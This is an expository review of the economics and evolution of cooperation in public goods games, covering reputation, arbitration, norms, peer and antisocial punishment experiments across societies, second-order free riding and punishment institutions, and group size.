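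Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out people who contribute to the public good but then accept help without giving any. Cooperation unravels when he adds them to a simplified version of the model. In the original model, however, anyone who refuses to help a deserving neighbour loses their good standing, which should deter such people as long as everyone can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The objection therefore makes the model's assumption of perfect information more important.

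### Knowing who did what

Panchanathan and Boyd assume that every member knows every other member's record. Powers and Lehmann doubt that this is realistic beyond small groups. In a simple model of indirect reciprocity, helping is stable only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. They cite simulations in which ten people observed each interaction, and helping was stable in groups of 20 but became very rare in groups of 100. They also cite an experiment in which people tried to remember whether each of 15 partners had cooperated last time, and got 24% wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong, so they seem to have been guessing about roughly half their partners. Gossip can fill some of the gaps, and hearing the same story from several people makes it more reliable, but in a large group a story has to pass through more people, any of whom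 may distort it.

Two people who watched the same event may disagree about it. In *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, Boyd and Mathew (2021) distinguish execution errors, where people know that they have failed to cooperate, from perception errors, where they wrongly believe that they cooperated. After an execution error, the person at fault can accept one refusal to cooperate in return, and cooperation resumes. After a perception error, that person sees the refusal as unprovoked and retaliates.

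Boyd and Mathew propose that two people in a dispute ask a third party to decide and accept the verdict, even if they privately disagree with it. In their two-person model, when errors are rare and the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, the arbitrator has to be right about three quarters of the time. Tossing a coin would not work, because the verdict has to depend partly on what people did. The Ju/'hoansi foragers of Botswana settle quarrels over food sharing in a similar way, by talking in a group until they agree. *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common* (Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gives the idea some support. The players who earned the most both used arbitration and forgave their partners.

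### Norms as a choice among equilibria

Even where information is good, the folk theorem doesn't predict what people will do, because a repeated game has so many equilibria. In the four-player game, these include everyone contributing, nobody contributing, and three people always contributing while the fourth never does. In the last case, the contributors still earn more than they would if cooperation collapsed, and none of them gains by stopping if δ is at least 0.75. Boyd and colleagues note that repetition with rewards and punishments can stabilise almost any behaviour, including "ruthless spite".

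Binmore sees social norms as the solution to this problem. He calls all of a society's repeated dealings its "game of life", and through a norm the society settles on one of the game's equilibria, much as the French settled on driving on the right and the English on the left. Societies with different histories can therefore have different norms, each of which is stable because nobody gains by breaking it alone.

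People needn't calculate the value of a good reputation to act in ways that protect it. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, discusses Binmore's example of a shopkeeper who takes a small boy's money and hands over the sweets. The shopkeeper may do so because it is right. In game-theoretic terms, the habit survives because a shopkeeper who cheated children would gain a few coins but lose customers once word got round. Binmore interprets generosity in experiments similarly. Kenyan villagers, for example, likened a public goods game to their customary collections for schools. On this view, people bring a norm from a repeated game into an experiment where following it no longer benefits them.

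The theory also implies that norms change when the game changes. Binmore's example is the Ache of Paraguay, hunter-gatherers who recently had to take up farming. He expects free riders to undermine their old custom of sharing widely, and stronger ideas of private property to replace it. But he admits the available reports make it hard to tell how far this has happened.

It is less clear why a society should arrive at a good equilibrium. Binmore thinks that evolution will normally lead to efficient ones, and cites computer simulations. Panchanathan and Boyd's model gives some reason to doubt this, because in it a wasteful custom can be as stable as a useful one.

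Binmore thinks the folk theorem describes small societies better than large ones, because the theorem assumes that people have no secrets from each other. Villagers can often see who stayed away from a day's work on the well, but a city's residents rarely know which of their neighbours evade taxes. Lehmann and colleagues argue that reciprocity can still work in a society of any size if people build institutions, such as courts and credit records, that supply the missing information and enforcement.

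## Peer punishment in experiments

Peer punishment means paying to reduce another group member's payoff. Unlike withholding contributions, it affects only its target, and unlike refusing favours, it doesn't depend on people having other dealings with each other. If players are selfish, the option to punish should make no difference among strangers, because nobody would pay to punish a person they will never meet again, and free riders would know this.

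### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested this prediction with 112 students in Zurich. Groups of four played the linear game with 20 tokens each and *m* at 0.4, as in the earlier example. In the punishment condition, each round had a second stage, in which players saw the others' individual contributions and could assign each of them up to ten "points" (the instructions used neutral language). Each point took away a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, but further points cost more, and all ten together cost 30.

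With these numbers, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens and the three contributors earn 24 each. If each contributor assigns one point, the free rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Each contributor pays only 1 token, so a group can deter free riding cheaply if its members are willing to punish.

Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had already let people pay to punish each other in 1992, in a common-pool resource game. But the same people met for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so a selfish player might have punished others to earn more in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter tried to remove this motive. In three of their five sessions, the computer reshuffled 24 students into new groups every round. In the other two, groups stayed together for ten rounds, but the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order,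 so nobody could tell who had free ridden in earlier rounds. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew when each block would end. The order of the blocks varied between sessions.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
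| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of students contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. In one group, all four members gave nothing at the end of the first block and everything at the end of the second. In changing groups, punishment stopped contributions from declining but didn't produce a common standard for how much to give, and contributions in the last round ranged from nothing to 20 tokens.

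Players mainly punished those who gave less than the others, and punished them more severely the further they fell short. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. When players who had given less than their full endowment were punished, they gave more in the next round in 89% of cases in fixed groups and 78% in changing groups.

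The threat alone also raised contributions. In the sessions that began without punishment, they jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had been punished. In a 2002 follow-up, Fehr and Gächter used a simpler rule, in which each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Cooperation was again high with punishment and broke down without it.

### Why this looked like strong reciprocity

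The evidence for strong reciprocity is that players punish free riders at what seems to be a lasting net cost to themselves. When group members change, a punished free rider who starts contributing will almost certainly benefit other people instead of the punisher. The high contributions are not evidence of generosity, because a selfish player who expects punishment does best by contributing.

Students in the changing groups still had a small chance of meeting again, so the working-paper version of the article (Fehr and Gächter 1999) also describes two sessions in which no two students met twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other changing groups, and students punished low contributors about as heavily. Some punished even in the last round, when it could no longer raise later contributions. Weak reciprocity can't explain these choices within the experiment,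 although people may have brought the habit of punishing from everyday life, as Binmore suggests of generosity in experiments.

Fehr and Gächter thought that anger was the immediate cause of punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine contributing 16 francs, in a group where two others gave 14 and 18 and the fourth gave 2, and then running into the fourth. The median answer for anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. It dropped to 4 when the respondent and the two others had given only 3 to 7 francs each. When people imagined being the free rider in the more generous group, they expected the others to be even angrier, with a median of 7. The encounters were imagined, but the answers match the way punishment in the game increased with the shortfall.

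The public goods game can't show what the angry person wants to achieve by punishing, though. Free riders always finish the contribution stage with more money than contributors, so a fine that costs the punisher less than the target both penalises free riding and narrows the gap in earnings. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) separated these motives with six short games, played by representative samples totalling 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In each game, one player could steal 20p, and the participant decided whether to pay 10p to punish. In one version, the thief started with so little money that stealing made the two players more equal. Someone who wants to enforce a rule against stealing should punish there, while someone who wants equal payoffs should not. In another, punishing a thief left both players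 with 40p, so both motives favoured it.

The most common strategy was never to punish. The people who did punish behaved more like egalitarians than like people trying to change the thief's behaviour. Motives for punishing theft may differ from motives for punishing someone who withholds a contribution, but the result suggests that some punishment in public goods games that looks like enforcement of cooperation comes from a dislike of unequal earnings. Punishing to level payoffs is still not selfish, because it costs the punisher money in a one-off game. Punishment may still work even if many players never punish. Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full cooperation, because the rest contribute when they fear punishment.

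### Contributions and earnings

Every punishment destroys money. At the 2002 price, a token spent on punishing removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. An additional token contributed to the fund adds only 0.6 to the group's total earnings in this game, so the group needs nearly seven extra tokens of contributions for each token spent on punishing just to break even. In general, punishment leaves a group richer if

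(*r* − 1) × extra contributions > spending on punishment + fines

Punishment can therefore increase contributions and still make everybody poorer. In Fehr and Gächter's first round with punishment, groups earned roughly 40% less than in the first round without it. Groups with fixed membership were earning more with punishment than without it by the fourth round, and about 20% more by the tenth. Groups whose membership changed earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, and finished about 10% ahead. Earnings with punishment overtook earnings without it because free riders learned to contribute, which left less to punish, and because contributions kept falling in the games without punishment.

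Whether punishment benefits the group therefore depends on the length of the game. In the earlier example, the three contributors spend 3 tokens to take 13.2 from the free rider, so the group loses 16.2. If the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and recovers its loss within two rounds. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the longer games, groups that could punish earned more overall than groups that couldn't, because the early losses were small compared with the later gains. Gächter (2014) describes the ideal punishment as a threat that people seldom have to carry out.

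### Punishing the contributors

The benefits of punishment depend on players punishing free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and punishment cost the same as in the 2002 experiment. In every city, some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, but in Muscat, Athens and some other cities, students punished high contributors about as severely as free riders.

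| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not possible, but little more than half as much when it was. The cities differed much more in how students used punishment than in how willing they were to contribute without it. Allowing punishment raised contributions at least weakly significantly in 11 of the 16 cities and did not change them significantly in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers had been generalising from the places where punishment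 works best.

Cities differed little in how severely people punished free riders, but greatly in how much antisocial punishment they had. Those with more of it had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Where it was common, punishing low contributors also raised their contributions less, which makes sense if people expect punishment whatever they do. Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups instead of cities. An additional point of antisocial punishment was associated with a fall in contributions about 2.6 to 4.3 times as large as the rise associated with an additional point for a free rider, so a little antisocial punishment could cancel out the benefit of more punishment aimed at free riders.

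These correlations don't establish that antisocial punishment lowered contributions everywhere. In cities where it later became common, students already gave less in the first round with punishment, before any punishment had taken place. They may have anticipated being punished, or the same attitudes may have led to both the low contributions and the antisocial punishment.

Herrmann and colleagues connected the differences to conditions outside the laboratory. They measured norms of civic cooperation by how strongly people in each country condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey. They measured the rule of law with an index that covers confidence in the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was more severe where either was weak. Punishment of free riders was more severe where civic norms were strong, but it was not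 significantly related to the rule of law.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside effective law and does not replace it. However, their statistics overstate the certainty of the link between antisocial punishment and national scores. The analysis includes around 20,000 opportunities for antisocial punishment and treats each group of four as independent, but the cities are in only 15 countries, and all the groups in a country share the same national scores. Boston and Muscat also differ in many other ways, and the researchers found that antisocial punishment varied with several other national indicators, including individualism.

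### Revenge

One reason for punishing a contributor is that contributors are the people most likely to have punished you. Herrmann and colleagues found that students engaged in more antisocial punishment after being punished in the previous round, an effect that was highly significant in seven cities. These students were guessing who had punished them, since nobody was told. In a questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter's students gave other explanations, such as making a mistake, wanting even generous people to give more, wanting to earn more than the others, and striking first at people they expected to punish them.

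Both experiments made revenge difficult by keeping punishers anonymous and ending each round after a single chance to punish. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. The threat of retaliation can thus protect free riders even if they rarely retaliate.

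### Varying fourteen features at once

Most experiments on punishment change only one or two features of the game. If one study finds that punishment raises earnings in long games and another finds that it doesn't in large groups, the two results don't show what happens in a long game with a large group. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, with *m* between 0.06 and 0.7. Other features included whether players could chat, see each other's earnings or reward each other, whether they knew when the game would end, and how much a punishment cost the punisher and took from the person punished.

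Researchers recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. In the first wave, they ran 320 versions once each to cover as many combinations of settings as possible. In the second, they ran 40 new versions 8 to 12 times each to test whether the patterns held.

In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. To compare earnings across different games, Alsobay and colleagues measured efficiency on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, with no punishments or rewards in either case. Average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 with punishment. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74% to 82%, and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

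The efficiency scale allows a rough estimate of the losses from punishment. If nobody punishes or rewards, efficiency equals the share of the endowment that people contribute, so the rise of 7 percentage points in the first wave should have added about 0.07. Efficiency instead fell by 0.08, which suggests that punishment destroyed about 0.15, or about twice what the extra contributions added. The estimate is rough because some groups could also reward each other. Punishment also had far less room to raise contributions than in Zurich, because people already contributed 73% without it. In Zurich, contributions without punishment were 38% in fixed groups and 19% in changing groups.

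The effect of punishment varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar versions of the game into 20 clusters. Punishment raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80 (43%) in the cluster where it helped most, and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (44%) in the cluster where it did the most harm. The second wave, which measured each version more precisely, had a similar range, from a gain of 29% to a loss of 44%.

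These extremes probably overstate the true range, because chance tends to push the highest and lowest of 20 estimates further from the average. Alsobay and colleagues attribute only a little over a third of the variation between their estimates to real differences between games. But their tests indicate that the effect of punishment varied by more than chance would produce. Differences in culture or laboratory procedure can't explain this, because all the groups came from the same online pools and used the same software.

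### What predicted the result

Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the 20 new pairs of games. The model's inputs were the features of each game and how efficient groups had been without punishment. Its predictions explained 53% of the variation. The researchers gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games. The average prediction in each group was hardly better than guessing the same number every time, and none of the 553 people beat the model.

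The model had only 20 pairs of games to predict, and its lead over the academics was not quite statistically significant. It also predicted the efficiency of groups with punishment rather than the change that punishment made, so part of its success may come from having the results of the same game without punishment.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the test games and measured how much worse the predictions became.

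| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises it |
| Money starts in the common fund | 18% | Raises it if players can give any amount, lowers it if they must give all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds raise it, but only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Raises it |
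| Fine relative to the cost of punishing | About 0% | No clear effect |

Communication mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves punishment, which would reduce both revenge and duplicated fines, but their experiment doesn't test this. Talking also helps groups cooperate when nobody can punish, so some of the apparent benefit of combining communication with punishment could come from communication alone. The model took account of each game's efficiency without punishment, but in the first wave each of these figures came from a single group, so it was a noisy measure of how well people cooperate in that kind of game.

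The result for longer games is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, in which groups recovered their losses without talking. Perhaps groups that cannot talk must be small to do this, like the groups of four in Zurich, or need more than the 30 rounds that Alsobay and colleagues allowed. The benefit of longer games was also smaller when players could see each other's earnings. Players may lose interest in enforcing a norm when they see that those who neither contribute nor punish earn more.

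The relative size of the fine showed no effect, which is surprising because a punishment that costs 1 token and takes 4 seems a much stronger deterrent than one that takes 1. The larger fine also destroys more money, so the two effects could offset each other. Alsobay and colleagues mention that their model may instead have picked up quirks of the first wave rather than a general pattern.

### What "punishment works" can mean

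There is good evidence that punishment raises contributions, at least on average and in many populations. Whether it makes a group better off depends on the game and on who is playing. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game in different populations, while Alsobay and colleagues varied the game within one population. Nobody yet knows whether letting people talk would make punishment beneficial in a city where antisocial punishment is common.

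Another problem is that experimenters usually compare punishment with having no remedy at all. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) reviews ways to keep contributions high without fines, including expressions of disapproval, advice from earlier players and grouping cooperative people together. Even if punishment looked profitable compared with doing nothing, a group that could raise contributions by talking would have little reason to add it unless the further gains exceeded its cost.

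Whether punishment works depends on the group, the period and the alternative it is compared with. Even when the threat of punishment makes a group as a whole better off, the members who punish can earn less than those who contribute but never punish, which makes it hard to explain why punishers don't die out.

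## Who bears the cost of punishing

Suppose four players have one unit each and *m* is 0.4. Three contribute and the fourth free rides. One contributor pays 0.3 to fine the free rider 1.2, and the other two contributors don't punish.

| Earnings per round | Nobody punishes | One contributor punishes | The free rider starts contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor who doesn't punish | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
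| Punisher | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Free rider | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The fine is large enough to deter free riding, because it leaves the free rider with less than the 1.6 they would have earned by contributing. But the punisher ends up with less than anyone else, including the free rider. The two players who contribute but don't punish, known as second-order free riders, earn the most. If people copy high earners, punishers will disappear, and so will the fines. Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone benefits from the deterrent whether or not they paid for it.

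If the group stays together and the free rider reforms, the punisher gains 0.4 a round and recovers the 0.3 spent on punishing in the first of those rounds. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) argues that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from games like this, where punishers can expect to come out ahead. But the second-order free riders gain the same 0.4 without punishing anyone, so the group faces something like the volunteer's dilemma. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups solved this dilemma without discussion by leaving the punishing to the member best able to do it, even when that member lost money by punishing.

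### When there is little to punish

Punishers lose more when they meet more free riders. Suppose groups of four form at random in a large population, with the costs and fines above. If half the population free rides, a punisher earns 0.45 less on average than a second-order free rider. If 1% free rides, the difference is only 0.009, so even a weak force in favour of punishing could sustain it. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) mentions two possible forces from earlier models: competition between groups and a tendency to copy whatever most people do.

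This argument assumes that cooperation is already common. A lone punisher among three free riders spends 0.9 on fining them and finishes the round with −0.5, while free riders in other groups earn 1. In a population of just punishers and free riders, punishers spread only if they make up more than a third.

Cooperation can still break down after that. When nobody free rides, punishers and second-order free riders both earn 1.6, so their shares of the population drift at random. If punishers fall below a sixth of the population, a free rider can expect to pay less in fines than the 0.6 saved by not contributing, and free riding returns.

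One remedy would be to punish second-order free riders too. But Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that people who don't join in this further punishment become third-order free riders, and so on without end. They also note that as long as everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would be willing to punish.

### Punishing only in numbers

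In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) attribute these problems to the unrealistic assumption that individuals punish alone and automatically. In the societies anthropologists have studied, people usually gossip first and act only when most of the group thinks punishment is justified.

In the model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 periods on average. At the start, people willing to punish pay to signal this to the others. They punish only if enough others have signalled, and otherwise they free ride like everyone else, so a lone punisher loses only the cost of the signal. Punishing also costs less when more people take part. Four people who punish a free rider together pay a quarter of what one person would pay alone.

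Second-order free riders can't completely displace these punishers, because some groups contain exactly the minimum number needed. If one punisher in such a group stopped, punishment would end and cooperation would collapse. This has the same structure as the threshold game, with punishing as the contribution, and it leads to a similar mixture of punishers and people who contribute but don't punish.

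In this model, as in the threshold game, punishment is hard to get started. Rare punishers die out when group members are unrelated. If average relatedness is 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, they can spread from small numbers, provided the multiplier is high enough. A multiplier of 4 is enough when the minimum is between two and four punishers, but a multiplier of 2 is not. The model also requires that each punisher lose less when more people punish, and that signalling reduce a player's payoff enough to deter people who would signal and then let others do the punishing. Here, signalling reduces the payoff by one and a half times as much as contributing does.

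Punishers might also survive by living near each other. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates two-player dilemmas on a grid, where mutual cooperation was worth 1 and each punishment cost 0.03. When people fined free riders among their neighbours, punishers came to dominate once the fine passed 0.12. When they fined free riders among their neighbours' neighbours, cooperation appeared at a fine of about 0.1, but larger fines allowed second-order free riders, who contribute but never punish, to displace the punishers. Cooperation returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58. The larger fines presumably also protected the second-order free riders, so living near other punishers is not always enough for punishers to survive.

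### The option to leave

Hauert and his co-authors added punishers to the model of optional participation, in which contributors, free riders and abstainers replace one another in a cycle. In their main example, the population has 100 members, groups have up to five, contributions are multiplied by 3 and abstainers earn 1. Punishing costs 0.3 and the fine is 1. Members rarely try a new strategy at random, so nearly everyone follows the same strategy until another happens to take over.

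A single free rider has about an 8% chance of taking over a population of contributors who don't punish. Abstainers then replace the free riders, and a single contributor or punisher has a 7% chance of replacing the abstainers. Only a second-order free rider, who contributes but doesn't punish, can take over a population of punishers, and this happens by luck, with a 1% chance. The population therefore spends 72% of the time dominated by punishers, 14% by contributors who don't punish, 9% by abstainers and 5% by free riders. If everyone has to take part, free riders dominate practically all the time.

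Second-order free riders still undermine punishment in this model from time to time, but the option to abstain lets punishers return. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) notes that without this option, punishers can eventually invade a population of free riders, but this can take so long that there is usually no cooperation.

The solution works only where people can opt out without being heavily punished. If punishers fine abstainers as heavily as free riders, they dominate 40% of the time instead of 72%, because the fines make it harder for them to spread among abstainers. Some public goods also don't allow people to opt out, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example.

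### Paying in advance

Sigmund and his co-authors compared peer punishment with a punishment fund that people pay into before the game starts, much as they might pay towards a police force. The fund makes second-order free riders easy to identify, because anyone can see who hasn't paid into it, even when everyone contributes to the public good and there is nobody to punish for free riding.

Whether people punish free riders individually or through a shared fund depends on whether second-order free riders, who contribute to the public good but not to punishment, are fined too. In a model population of 100 where both kinds of punishment are available, peer punishers dominate about 95% of the time if second-order free riders go unpunished. If both kinds of punisher also fine second-order free riders, the population pays into the fund practically all the time. In both cases, free riders take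 over unless people can opt out of the game.

The fund costs the same whether or not anyone free rides. In the simulations, full cooperation is worth 2 to each player under peer punishment but only 1.3 with a fund, because everyone pays 0.7 into it. Players who copy high earners can therefore end up with an arrangement that is more stable than peer punishment but leaves them all poorer. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how people would set up the fund or who would supervise those in charge of it.

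*Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* reports that people can adopt costly punishment institutions by voting, but that these institutions are at risk when the voters are not the same group that shares the public good.

### Choosing a regime and handing it on

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between two communities that played a public goods game. Members of one could only contribute, while members of the other could also pay to penalise those who gave little. According to Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, the experiment had 84 participants in seven groups of 12, and members of the second community could also reward cooperators. People were reluctant to join the second community at first, but according to the summary that Bownds (2006) quotes, everybody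 eventually moved there and cooperated strongly.

People who join a community where free riders can be fined probably don't intend to free ride, so contributors who join have less reason to fear being exploited. Henrich (2006), a commentary on the experiment, describes how the same thing could happen between societies. Groups that punish free riders would do better, and others would then move to them or copy their more successful members. This could supply the weak force that punishers need once cooperation is common. It doesn't settle who does the punishing within the group, though, since someone can move to a community with punishment and never punish anyone.

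Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied whether groups could pass on the practice of punishing. Each "generation" was ten students at the University of California, Davis, who played ten rounds. Each student could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally. Each person who chose to punish took 10 cents from every low contributor, so it took four punishers to cancel the 40 cents a free rider saved. In one experiment, each generation left written advice, which the researchers read aloud to the next. In the other, some students came back to play alongside newcomers.

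The results depended heavily on the price of punishing.

| Cost of punishing, per round | Average number of students punishing, out of ten, in the last three generations |
|---|---|
| Free | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

At 1 cent, punishing fell to a low level in all four lineages and then rose until about four or five students were doing it, roughly the number needed to make free riding pointless. At 2 cents it stayed low, and at 5 cents it sometimes rose for several generations but then fell back. Punishing was more common at 5 cents than at 2, perhaps because there were only three lineages at each of these higher prices.

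Students decided whether to punish at the same time as they decided what to contribute, so they paid even when there were no free riders. This makes the arrangement more like a fund paid in advance than ordinary peer punishment. When punishing cost 1 cent, four punishers cost the group 4 cents a round, while full cooperation earned it 500 cents. At 2 cents, the group would still have gained far more than it spent, but few students were willing to pay. The experiment is encouraging evidence that people can pass on a norm of punishing, but it suggests that they will do so reliably only when punishing costs them almost nothing.

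### Which strategies a model allows

None of the evolutionary models above lets free riders punish contributors, although Herrmann and colleagues found this antisocial punishment in all 16 cities they studied. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) added the missing punishment strategies to the model with abstainers. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured a good deal of antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak concluded that people mostly use punishment to protect themselves against potential competitors.

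*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares three versions of the game that differ only in who can punish whom.

| Number of strategies | Who can punish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Contributors can punish free riders | Punishers are the most common type, and cooperation is high |
| 9 | Anyone taking part can punish anyone else taking part | The same, if payoffs strongly affect who copies whom |
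| 24 | Anyone, including abstainers, can punish anyone | Cooperation collapses |

Cooperation survives in the version with nine strategies, which includes antisocial punishment. It collapses in the largest version because participants can punish abstainers. The likely reason is that the population escapes universal free riding only when people start to abstain, and free riders can prevent this by fining abstainers.

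Whether people can punish abstainers depends on the activity. Hauert and his co-authors give the examples of collecting mushrooms instead of joining a hunt, and staying at home instead of joining a raid. The hunters may not care about the mushroom picker, and the mushroom picker can't see which hunters are slacking. But the raiders could easily treat the person who stayed at home as a coward and punish them.

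García and Traulsen argue more generally that modellers who pick a few strategies by hand can build their conclusion into the model. In the original version, two of the four strategies contribute and only one free rides, so contributing would be twice as common as free riding even if payoffs had no effect. They recommend including every strategy that is as complex as the one the modeller wants to explain, even if nobody has observed it, because a strategy that stays rare can still help a population move into or out of cooperation. They also want modellers to specify who can observe and punish whom. A larger set of strategies can still be unrealistic. The 24-strategy version, for example, lets abstainers punish people for contributions they may have no way of seeing.

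*Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that another proposed solution, the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, also fails once free riders can punish.

### Paying the punishers

If punishers die out because punishing costs them money, a group could pay them to do it. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, modelled a population playing two-player dilemmas in which an outside institution rewards people for punishing free riders or rewarding cooperators. These payments substantially increased cooperation and total welfare, even after subtracting the cost of the rewards. Rewarding people who only cooperated had little effect. But the institution in this model always acts and never has to compete, so the model doesn't explain why anybody would keep paying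 for it.

Paying punishers may also change how people respond to punishment. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this with American participants in a simpler game. One player received $20 and could keep it or split it equally with a second player. In some versions, a third player could then reduce the first player's earnings, whether or not the first had shared. In the first experiment, about 58% shared with no punisher and 59% with an unpaid one, but only 49% shared when the punisher received a bonus for punishing.

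In a second experiment, with repeated rounds, paid punishers fined 72% of the players who kept everything, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. They also fined 23% of those who had shared, compared with 8%. Keeping everything therefore raised a player's risk of a fine by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and 43 with unpaid ones, so payment slightly strengthened the financial incentive to share. Sharing still fell in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had seen how those punishers would behave.

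Alam and Rai argue that a fine signals that keeping the money was wrong when the punisher gains nothing from it, but that if the punisher earns a bonus, players may conclude only that the punisher wanted the bonus. In a third experiment, the researchers programmed the punishers to fine everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap in sharing between games with paid and unpaid punishers did not close. It disappeared only in a fourth experiment, where punishers could fine only players who had kept everything. The researchers also repeated the basic result in a public goods game, which is more relevant here because contributing to a common fund differs somewhat from sharing $20 with one person.

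People did not foresee these effects. Of 399 participants in the second player's position, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 if they had chosen no punisher. A group could therefore vote for paid enforcement, or move to a community that has it, and end up worse off.

Alam and Rai tested bonuses for punishing, which are more like quotas for arrests or traffic tickets than fixed salaries. They did not test salaries, so their results do not show that paid enforcement in general reduces cooperation. An enforcer on a fixed salary earns nothing extra by fining the innocent. The fourth experiment suggests that even bonuses may do little harm if people know that enforcers can punish only those who broke the rules. But somebody has to keep enforcers within those limits,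 and Alam and Rai point out that this creates another second-order dilemma, since everyone benefits from honest enforcers but each person would rather leave the supervision to others.

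## Whether results from small groups hold in very large ones

Most of the experiments described so far had fewer than 20 players, but a tax system or a campaign against overfishing may need contributions from millions of people. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a public good, and that very large ones normally provide none at all unless someone coerces their members or rewards them individually.

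Olson gave three reasons to expect larger groups to have more trouble providing a shared good. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for the good themselves, and organising costs more. He also thought it mattered whether anyone notices a missing contribution. If one of five members stops paying, the others' costs visibly rise and they may stop too, so that member has a reason to keep paying. In a group of a million, nobody reacts because nobody notices. Olson added that this depends on information as well as numbers, because a group can publicise who has contributed.

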